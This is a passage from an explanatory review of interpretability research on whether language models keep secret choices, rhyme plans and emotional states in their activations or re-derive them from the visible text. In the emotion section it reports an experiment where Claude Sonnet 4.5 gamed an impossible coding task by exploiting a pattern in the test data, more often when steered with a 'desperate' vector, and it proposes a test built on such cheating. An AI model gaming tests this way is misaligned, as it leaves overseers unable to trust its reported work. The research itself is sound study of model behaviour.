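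Both kinds of model compute a state at every position, but they don't have to use each state to compute the next. In the ideal version of the associative algorithm, position 8 combines reshuffles 7 and 8 in the first layer, adds 5 and 6 in the second, and adds the first four in the third. Position 7 also completes its own state in the third layer, which is too late for position 8 to use. Position 8 takes only the seventh reshuffle from position 7. If we overwrote the finished state at position 7, the model would give a wrong answer at step 7 but still give the right one at step 8.

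Some intermediate states do matter, since the product of the first four reshuffles is also the state at step 4. A probe would find the correct state at all eight positions either way, so researchers would have to change the states one at a time to find out which ones the model uses later.

### What decides when the work happens?

The answer depends partly on the task. The sentiment of a review is a single value that helps predict many of the words that follow, so it is probably worth computing at once. Working out the contents of seven boxes in advance is much less useful if the later question is about only one. Tang and colleagues also suspect that models have less need to update the boxes because the text names every object, which lets them retrieve the answer directly.

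Some evidence suggests that a single model changes its method with the task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of Gemma-2-27B's vectors turns from one token to the next. When the model predicted steps in a random walk on a hidden grid, more context made the path straighter and the predictions better. When it learned a task from question-and-answer examples, its accuracy was not related to the straightness of the path in this way. The researchers did not intervene on the vectors, so these results show a difference in geometry but don't directly show a difference in when the model does its work.

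Training determines which results are useful for a model to compute at each position. Li, Guo and Andreas rewarded their models for the correct order after every reshuffle, whereas ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Training also affects which algorithm a model learns. Models that first learned to predict parity went on to use the shortcut, and some models learned a different method when the same data was presented in a different order. Model size made little difference. It is unclear how far these findings apply to ordinary text, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) argues that problems of intermediate difficulty may represent real tasks better than five-object reshuffling does.

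Depth limits how much work a model can leave until the end. Llama-3-8B could add three numbers after doing nothing specific to the problem for 15 layers, so it had little need to start sooner. Llama-3-70B fetched the answer about Carla's cup around layer 56 of 80, which left about 24 layers for any further steps. A question that required several more lookbacks in a row might not fit. If models do calculate in advance, we would expect it to be clearest in tasks that barely fit into the available layers.

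The order of question and evidence may matter most, because a model can't tailor its processing to a specific question it hasn't seen. Tang and colleagues always named the box last. In the reshuffling task, training had fixed the question before the models read any evidence. The two studies also differ in their tasks and training.

A direct comparison would use the same model and story in two versions. In the first, the question "How many coins does Tara have left?" would come only at the end, and in the second it would also come before the story. In both, we would block attention to the story's first sentence before the final question. If knowing the question makes the model subtract as it reads, it should answer 12 more often in the second version. We could then ask how many coins Tara had at the start. A model that had kept only the 12 could not work this out.

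## Does a model keep a choice or a plan that it has not written down?

The text of the coin story contained everything the model needed to work out the answer, but if we ask a model to think of a number and keep it secret, the text contains no answer. When the model replies "Got it!", it may have stored a number in its cache, or it may not choose one until we ask.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) discusses twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The paper argues that a model in the first role never commits to an object. In effect, it keeps open every object that fits its answers so far. Such a model could play without contradicting itself, then name any object that still fit at the end. Consistent answers alone are therefore no evidence that the model chose an object at the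 start.

### A secret number between 1 and 10

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models keep a secret choice by comparing answers across many conversations. They told 17 models to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate trials they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

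Suppose the model fixes a number $X$ before the question and answers honestly. It then says yes to $i$ exactly when $X = i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} P(X = i) = 1$$

The sum is 1 whatever the model's preferences are. If it always picks 7, the question about 7 contributes 1 and the others contribute 0. If it picks all ten numbers equally often, each question contributes 0.1. The derivation also requires that the question doesn't influence the choice, which is true of a number already in the cache when the question arrives.

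Ten of the 17 models had a sum below 0.05, and seven of them never output "yes" in 2,000 answers. (An eleventh, o1-mini, has a published score of −0.005, which is impossible for a sum of probabilities.) Huang and colleagues suggest that these models had not stored a number and instead estimated how likely the guess was to be right. Since a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, "no" is the safer answer. But the prompt also told the models not to reveal the number, so a model could have stored a 7 and still answered "no" to 7 because of that instruction.

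Three models came close to 1: Llama-3.1-8B with 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085, and Llama-3.1-405B with 1.195. The standard error of GPT-4o's score is about 0.06, so it is compatible with exactly 1. But this seems to be a coincidence, because the score changed greatly when the researchers changed the range of numbers:

| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
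|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sum | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 0.92 | 2.03 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0 |

Even a reliable sum of 1 would not show that a model had stored a number. A model that hasn't chosen a number, but answers yes to each of the ten numbers one time in ten, also gets 1. So does a model that works out its choice afresh for each question and always gets 7. GPT-4o came close to this second pattern when the researchers lowered its temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At 0.1, its sum was 0.985, of which 0.895 came from the question about 7. People also pick 7 unusually often, so a model could easily have learned this preference from its training text.

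The individual answers are more informative than their sum. In the published script, the text before the question is the same in every trial, so the cache is the same too, apart from rounding, and any number stored in it would also be the same. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. It can't have stored 7 in some of these trials and 6 in others. Either it stored one number and often misreported it, or it judged each guess afresh.

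### Contradictions within one game

Huang and colleagues' second test checks whether a model contradicts itself within a single conversation. The researchers ask the model to think of an object, then to answer up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. The model fails as soon as no object on the researchers' list fits all its answers. GPT-4o passed 13.5% of 200 trials, and GPT-4o mini passed none.

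Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control experiments make this doubtful. In one, they told GPT-4o the object at every step, so it had nothing to remember. In another, they gave it the correct ranking of objects by weight, size and so on.

| Information in GPT-4o's context | Trials without a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Only the game | 13.5% |
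| The rankings | 3.0% |
| The object, at every step | 21.0% |
| Both | 27.5% |

Even when the object was visible in its context, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 79% of trials. A model that had stored the object perfectly might do no better, so failing this test is weak evidence that a model has stored nothing.

The third test is based on a magic trick. The researchers tell the model to think of four numbers, then duplicate, move and remove them until one is left. If the model makes no mistakes, this number matches one that it set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama-3.1-405B, reported matching numbers in 26% of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so in all of them. But the researchers asked for both numbers only at the end, so a reasoning model could have picked its four numbers at that point and carried out every step in writing.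 A model could also pass by giving 7 for both numbers, and about two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

The newest models in these experiments date from April 2025, and the yes-no game used models from 2024. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the problems with interpreting them apply to any model.

### Hangman and private notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that better models won't solve the problem if they can see only the public conversation. Suppose a model hosts a game of Hangman and the letters so far are ?A?E, which fits both "cake" and "game". The player guesses K. If the secret is "cake", the host must fill in the K, and if it is "game", the host must reject it. But the model sees the same text in both cases, so its possible replies have the same probabilities in both, and it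 can't reliably give the right reply in each.

This proof rules out less than it seems to, because it assumes that either word could be the secret after exactly the same text. A model that always chose "cake" after this opening could keep that choice for the whole game without the player knowing. In our earlier notation, a transformer's secret must be a function of the text, $S = f(C)$. The text can therefore determine the secret without stating it, but two games with identical text can't have different secrets.

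In practice, the models that Baldelli and colleagues tested rarely kept to one secret word. The researchers ran 50 games in each condition with two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which are open-weight reasoning models. After four turns, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one particular word, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fit. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed. They repeated the test with a game in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness.

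| Game and treatment of the private reasoning | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, deleted after each turn | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Illness, deleted after each turn | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |

If the private reasoning stays in the context, the model can look up the word there. A short private note works about as well. When the software had the models rewrite such a note in full after every turn, they passed 76 to 100% of the Hangman games, and the notes were usually under 100 tokens.

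Deleting the reasoning between turns in effect restarts the model, so nothing in the cache can retain information from that reasoning. The low scores therefore don't show whether the cache entries of the public reply could carry the chosen word, as the summary entries in Memento carried traces of a hidden passcode. To find out, we could let the model choose a word in its reasoning and reply "I've picked one", then hide the reasoning but keep the original cache entries for the reply.

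Baldelli and colleagues also document failures at Hangman in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. These models already have successors, but the researchers attribute the failures to the chat software, which discards the model's reasoning between turns. A stronger model on the same software would still have to work out the same word from the visible conversation on every turn.

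### Deferred commitment

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice through a whole game. The model chose one of ten numbers or objects, and another model asked it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which option it had chosen, while the original game continued without this question. From one turn to the next, GPT-4o's reported choice changed 43% of the time with numbers and 23% with objects. DeepSeek-V3.1's changed 38% of the time with both. Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' hidden goals shift during the game.

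Shkolnikov (2026) objects in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that there may have been no hidden choice to shift. The paper introduces the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The question "Which option did you choose?" adds text to the context, and the model may settle on an option only when it processes that text. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero for most of the models, so those models' reports probably changed because the text changed, not because of random sampling.

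To test this, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software inserted the "DONE", so the text up to this point was the same in every game. When asked for their choice, the models spread their answers over the ten options. When the instructions instead included the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8.", the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and their answers almost stopped drifting between turns.

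The identical text rules out a choice that differs from game to game, but the model could still make the same choice every time, such as option 7. The spread of answers is evidence against this, because we would expect a model with a stored 7 to favour it strongly when asked.

Shkolnikov writes that the models "retained" the choice reliably when there was one. But the sentence naming option 8 was still in the context, so the models could have read it again for each question. The result shows that they can report a choice from the text, but not whether they can keep one in their activations. The next step would be to hide that sentence after "DONE" while keeping the later cache entries.

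Training can make a model's reported choices more stable without showing whether the model stores them. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep its later answers close to its first one, which cut the share of answers that changed from 37% to 14%. The training may have taught the model to store a choice, or it may equally have taught it to ignore the intervening questions and work out the same preference from the list each time.

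### Reading an answer before the model states it

Some 2026 experiments look for a commitment before the model reports it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated how likely the model would be to continue with either verdict:

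$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A value of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability shared by the two verdicts. The researchers counted the model as committed from the point where $\delta$ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 and no longer changed sides. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. In eight cases, the model committed early to a wrong answer, so $\delta$ tracks the model's eventual answer rather than the correct one. A linear probe could read $\delta$ accurately from the activations.

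But the measure in effect tests, at every token, what the model would answer if it had to stop there. All four numbers stayed in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the sum again each time. Zhang and colleagues also changed the activations, which shifted $\delta$ but didn't reliably change the verdict the model wrote.

Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, were more successful at changing the outcome. They gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with conflicting answers to a question, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year of Ireland's independence. A direction in layer 13 almost perfectly separated cases where the model later used the first document from cases where it used the second. When they pushed the activations along this direction, the model answered from the second document 74.7% of the time, up from 51.5%. Pushing the other way lowered the share to 32.2%, and random directions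 made almost no difference. The effect was much weaker in Gemma 3 1B, where pushing along the direction changed 28 answers in 960 attempts, compared with two for a random direction.

The signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer itself and much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response. This timing suggests that the model chooses a document only as it writes the answer. The choice is still "hidden" in the sense that the user can't see that the model has chosen one document over another.

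### Preparing for later words

A plan is a choice about text that the model hasn't written yet. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's activations might contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next token. An example would be subtracting 5 from 17 before the sentence about the harbour. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later too. A probe that predicts a later word can succeed in either case.

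Wu and colleagues separated the two with "myopic" training. In ordinary training, an error at a later token also adjusts what the model computes at the earlier positions used to predict that token. Myopic training removes that adjustment, so it doesn't train the model to prepare information for later tokens. If a myopic model predicts text almost as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary model can't be gaining much from pre-caching. They found this in small models such as GPT-2, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

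*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a related test on Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens several positions ahead, then checked which features it used. The map relied less on features associated with pre-caching than on features that directly help predict the next token, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. However, such a map could miss some preparation. For example, a stored 17 that the model later uses in a subtraction might not predict any particular later word.

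How far ahead a model encodes information also seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar encoded information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps. This makes sense, because a wrong first step on a path can make it impossible to reach the destination.

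*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of a plan, under which a representation must both cause the model to produce a specific later word or concept and shape the words that lead up to it. In Qwen-3 models that plan in this sense, features for "accountant" make the model write "an" rather than "a" before it. The ability to plan increases with size across models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In rhyming couplets, the models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom plan far ahead.

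### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a separate network to break the model's activations into millions of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

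They then suppressed these two features and added one for "green", at a single token in each trial. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. The experiment is close to a conflict test, because the first line still set up a rhyme with "grab it" while the altered state favored "green". According to the summary in *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases in a sample of 25 poems.

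This is much better evidence for a standing state than a consistent answer in a guessing game, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were also active together, so at that point the model had more than one candidate word, much like the objects still possible partway through a game of twenty questions.

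Most of the open models tested don't use the line break in this way. Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model processed one line, they replaced its vectors at a single position, in every layer, with those from the other line. They then counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the other first line instead.

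| Model | Vectors replaced at the last word | Vectors replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Each percentage comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of lines, so the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is far too large to be sampling error. Probes could also decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models, which is another case of information that is present but apparently unused.

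In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced only what these heads carried from the last word, the rhyme changed in 57% of samples. Replacing the whole vector in the best single layer changed it in 63%.

Jacopin looked for the effect in small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the vectors at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In a separate test, Jacopin added a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break. The word appeared immediately, as the first word of the line, in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Jacopin treats these results as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it. The small models may not plan, or the tested features may not be the ones that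 represent plans, since Jacopin selected them for their effect on the output.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion for 23 models. The researchers calculated the average difference between activations for two families of rhymes and added it at the end of the first line. Adding it at the last word shifted the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B. This steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma2-9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "light" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

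The result at the last word is compatible with re-derivation, because changing the vectors there would also affect a model that looks back at that word whenever it needs a rhyme. The line break is more informative because it is a carrier separate from the word that sets the rhyme. Even there, the model may have stored only a copy of the sound, such as "-ight", and not yet chosen a word. The same ambiguity exists between a stored 12 and stored copies of 17 and 5. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for whole words such as "rabbit" suggest that the model had stored more than the sound.

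### What blocking attention to the previous line would add

Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2-9B that attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line. In four example couplets, changing only the output of these heads reproduced 59 to 93% of the effect of steering. The model therefore seems to look up the rhyme again as it writes, rather than pass it along from word to word. They also ablated the corresponding attention in Gemma3-27B to check whether it matters there.

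To locate the plan, we would have to block the last word and the line break separately. Each block would start after the model has processed the line break and cover every layer and every token of the second line. The simplest hypotheses then make different predictions:

| Blocked positions | If the line break stores the rhyme | If the model looks back at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Last word | The line still rhymes | The rhyme is lost |
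| Line break | The rhyme is lost | The line still rhymes |
| Both | The rhyme is lost | The rhyme is lost |

Based on Ma and Rui's results, we would expect Gemma-3-27B to resemble the first column and Qwen3-32B the second. Replacing the vector at the line break shows that the model responds to a rhyme put there, but it can't show whether the information the model stores naturally is enough. Blocking the last word would test this. The block would also have to cover the rest of the first line, because those words may help the model guess the last one.

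We could test for a continuously active plan by changing when the block begins. Suppose Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", and we now block the whole first line and the line break. If Claude still writes "rabbit", the positions in the second line may be carrying the plan. But "starving" might suggest a rabbit even to a model that has never seen the first line. Maar and colleagues have used a suitable control, in which they gave models only the second line, without its last word, and measured how often the models produced the right rhyme. If the blocked run produced the rhyme more often than this control, the difference would have to come from what the cache entries hold beyond the words themselves.

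## Does a model carry a lasting emotion or disposition through a conversation?

People can stay upset for hours after an upsetting event. A model's replies can also keep a worried tone for many turns after a user shares bad news. The model may have stored an emotional state when it processed the news, or it may work out a suitable tone again for each reply, because the news is still in its context.

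"Emotion" here means a representation in the model that affects what it writes. These experiments don't address whether a model feels anything.

### Measuring an emotion in a model

The most detailed study comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has several successors by now. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as "calm" or "desperate", without using the word for the emotion. They then recorded the model's residual stream on each story and averaged it over all positions from the 50th token onward. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average over all the stories about emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

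$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{h}_{e'}$$

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the directions along which activations varied most in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues. To measure an emotion at a token, they calculated how strongly the residual stream there points along $v_e$, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

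These vectors affect what Claude does. In one coding task, the tests required an impossibly fast program, but a program could pass by exploiting a pattern in the test data. Claude cheated this way in 30% of attempts. It cheated in every attempt when the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" vector, and in none when they subtracted it. One example transcript with the vector added showed no visible sign of emotion, so this kind of representation can change a choice without being visible in the text. But the researchers applied the vector throughout each attempt, so the experiment doesn't show how long such a state would last on its own.

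### Why the researchers call the vectors local

Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion vectors as "local" because they track the emotion that matters for the current or next few words, not the constant state of one character. During the user's message, the vectors mostly reflect the user's emotion, and during the reply, the emotion that suits the reply. In one coding transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's programs kept failing and less active once a cheating program passed.

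The researchers also wrote 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions. When a text mentioned one of them again, for example as "her", that person's emotion became active in the later layers while the other person's stayed low. The model therefore seems to retrieve an emotion when it becomes relevant. But each text named the emotions, so the model could have retrieved a word such as "calm" from the text instead of a stored conclusion about the person.

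The vectors' locality is more informative because of how the researchers built them. They averaged over almost every position in a story, so the average would have included any constant representation of a character's emotion. Yet even on the original stories, the vectors were most active where the text expressed or implied the emotion.

Earlier context still influences later tokens. In one test, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. During the description, activation of the "happy" vector hardly differed between the two versions in the early layers. In the late layers it continued to differ, but only slightly for most of the description. The difference became large again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

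The colon before the reply is the same in every conversation, so any emotional difference there must have come from earlier positions. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion values at the colon with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply, for eight messages. The correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the full stop at the end of the user's message. The model therefore seems to have prepared the tone of its reply by the time it reaches the colon.

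Neither result shows that later tokens use a stored emotion, because every word about the party could attend directly to "hard" or "good", and every word of the reply could attend to the user's whole message. The colon resembles the line break in the rhyming experiments, where probes could find the coming rhyme even in models that didn't seem to use it there. To test whether the reply depends on the colon, we could replace the colon's cache entries with ones from a conversation with a different mood.

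### Persistence that visible text could explain

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) tracked emotion over a longer span. They gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B emotional messages in the style of Reddit posts, had them write replies of up to 512 tokens, and trained a probe to identify the original message's emotion from the models' activations during the reply. The emotion remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

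The original message stayed in the context, so the models could have used it again at every token. The wording of the reply could also reveal the emotion. Zhang and Zhong suggest that the models keep a calming or sympathetic tone after an angry or fearful message, but return to neutral soon after acknowledging good news. A probe could detect that difference in tone even if the model stored nothing about the user. Training a second classifier on the reply's text alone would show how much the activations add.

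A gradual recovery from an upsetting event is also weaker evidence of a stored emotion than it seems. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave agents an explicit emotional state that carried over from turn to turn. These agents recovered gradually after hostile messages and showed hysteresis, meaning that their state depended on what had happened before as well as on the current turn. Agents whose emotion was recalculated from each turn separately did neither. In its simplest form, such a state follows the rule

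$$a_t = (1-\lambda)\,a_{t-1} + \lambda u_t = \lambda \sum_{k \ge 0} (1-\lambda)^k\, u_{t-k}$$

where $a_t$ is the emotional state at turn $t$, $u_t$ is how friendly or hostile that turn was, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the state changes. The middle expression updates a stored state. The sum on the right gives the same value using only the past turns. A language model with the whole conversation in its context could calculate something like that sum afresh for each reply, so it could recover just as gradually without storing an emotion.

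### The search for a continuously active emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked directly for a representation of a speaker's emotion that is active at every token, even when the emotion doesn't affect the current words. They created five kinds of dialogue, each with an introduction describing a character's emotional state, and varied how that state relates to what the character later says. They then trained a single linear classifier on activations from all five kinds to pick the right emotion out of 15. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

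| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Talks about other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topic is the most relevant condition, because the character's words should reveal the least about the emotion. Accuracy was lowest in that condition, but still almost six times chance. However, the held-out dialogues were of the same five kinds as the training data, so the classifier could have learned patterns specific to how the researchers generated them.

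To check this, the researchers ran the classifier on a large collection of ordinary documents. Its responses were very weak overall, and the passages with the strongest responses had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the classifier may have fitted quirks of its training data, and were reluctant to treat its accuracy as evidence of a continuously active emotion.

The classifier's weak responses across ordinary documents are better evidence against it than the neutral-looking content of its top passages. A detector of unexpressed emotions should sometimes respond to neutral text, and only the earlier part of the document would show whether it was right. The strongest responses can also be misleading, even for ordinary emotion vectors. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted the same 171 vectors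 from Gemma-2-27B and found that at least 52% of them peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. Even in documents containing the word for the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may represent a lasting emotional state, if one exists, nonlinearly, so a linear classifier could miss it. They suggest it may instead be implicit in the cached keys and values, so that attention can retrieve it when needed. They also say that an apparently consistent mood may come from the model activating similar emotion concepts again at each step.

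The second suggestion covers two of our hypotheses. Suppose a user says she has received an eviction notice. The model might infer that she is desperate, store that inference at the next full stop, and recall it ten turns later. Or the cache might contain only the eviction notice, and the model might infer her desperation again each time it replies. In both cases, the emotion is "implicit in the keys and values", and the vectors become active only when they are needed for the reply. The findings on locality are evidence against a continuously active emotion, but they don't distinguish recall from re-derivation.

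### "Persistent policy states" in reasoning models

A disposition need not be emotional. For example, a model may keep checking its work for several sentences before moving on to a final answer. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) looked for such phases in pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version trained to reason in writing.

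They took the residual stream at the last token of each sentence of reasoning and compressed it into a shorter vector $z_t$. Then they fitted a statistical model in which the reasoning is always in one of a few hidden states, $s_t$, and each state has its own rule for how the vector changes:

$$P(s_{t+1}=j \mid s_t=i) = T_{ij}, \qquad z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

$T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ describe the typical change within a state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. Persistence is the probability of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next. If persistence is 0.9, a state lasts ten sentences on average, since $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

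Training for reasoning increased persistence from 0.70 to 0.82 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.79 in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, but barely changed it in the other two pairs. It more consistently made transitions between states less random. On school mathematics problems that both versions of Qwen2.5-14B solved, however, states lasted an average of 2.9 sentences in the base model and 8.7 in the reasoning model. A higher success rate can't explain this difference, because both versions solved these problems.

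The order of the sentences also matters. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences' vectors before fitting the statistical model, the average duration in the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 8.0 sentences to 3.0, and the fitted states no longer helped predict the next vector.

A model that keeps nothing from one sentence to the next could show all this persistence, because rebuilding the cache from the text after every sentence would give the same states. The equation gives $z_{t+1}$ in terms of $z_t$, but it describes the fitted pattern, not how the transformer computes its next vector.

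The states also correspond to differences visible in the text. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning, such as self-checking or giving the final answer. In the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one state covered 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. If four sentences in a row check a calculation, the model may simply be inferring from the previous sentences, each time, that a check is under way.

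Two of the study's interventions bear on this question but don't settle it. In the first, which they call a state swap, the researchers shuffled the state labels in their fitted equations, and predictions became worse. This shows that the states have different dynamics, but the researchers did not alter the language model itself. In the second, they changed the activations of two base models, nudging them every 20 tokens towards the transitions typical of the reasoning version. They tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 60% of the school mathematics problems in this set at least once in eight new attempts.

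That improvement is less dramatic than it appears, because the comparison score was zero only because of how the problems were selected. If a base model solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row. After failing, it still has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight attempts without any help. Repeated nudges also can't show whether a state lasts. To test that, we would have to nudge the model once, keep the text that follows the same, and measure whether later activations still differ when the model can no longer attend to the altered position.

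### What a test of lasting emotion would look like

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have hidden an emotional exchange after some neutral turns and tested whether it still affects a later choice. In the nearest experiment, Afendulev and colleagues gave hybrid models a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, followed by a neutral question. Another model judged whether the answer was in character. Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.69 normally, 0.49 with only the recurrent state from the persona text, and 0.14 with only the attention cache.

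At least some models with a recurrent state can therefore keep a disposition after losing access to the text that introduced it. Two of the nine models did better with the attention cache than with the recurrent state, Falcon-H1-7B slightly (0.29 against 0.25) and Falcon-H1-34B clearly (0.33 against 0.18). Ordinary transformers have no recurrent state, and the question followed the persona with no neutral turns in between.

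For an ordinary transformer, the conversation could have four parts:

1. a neutral opening, which stays visible in every run so that the model keeps its attention sinks;
2. an exchange in which a user either berates the assistant over a string of failures or calmly discusses the same work, in the same number of tokens;
3. ten neutral turns about gardening, with both sides scripted in advance;
4. a coding task whose tests no honest program can pass.

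The gardening replies are scripted because a model that wrote its own might sound subdued after the upsetting version. Its mood would then be visible in the text and would persist even after a restart. The exchange also shouldn't give the model a practical reason to cheat, such as a threat to replace it if the next program fails.

We would measure how much more often the model cheats after the upsetting version:

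$$\Delta = P(\text{cheats} \mid \text{upsetting}) - P(\text{cheats} \mid \text{calm})$$

In the first run, the whole conversation stays visible. In the second, we block attention to the exchange in every layer, starting with the first token of the coding task. In the third, a restart, we recompute the neutral turns without the exchange but keep their position numbers. The remaining text is then identical in the upsetting and calm versions, so $\Delta$ must be zero apart from rounding and chance. If a difference remains in the second run, it must come from the cache entries of the neutral turns.

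| $\Delta$ with everything visible | $\Delta$ with the exchange blocked | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| About zero | About zero | The exchange has no lasting effect on this choice, so the test can't detect storage |
| Clearly positive | About the same | The neutral turns hold enough information to produce the effect |
| Clearly positive | Smaller but above zero | The neutral turns hold some of it, and access to the exchange adds more |
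| Clearly positive | About zero | The effect depends on the cache entries of the exchange itself |

The last row would favour re-derivation without proving it, because the block also hides the final full stop of the exchange, where the model might have stored its emotional reaction. We could repeat the test with only that full stop visible. If the effect came back, the full stop would be a carrier.

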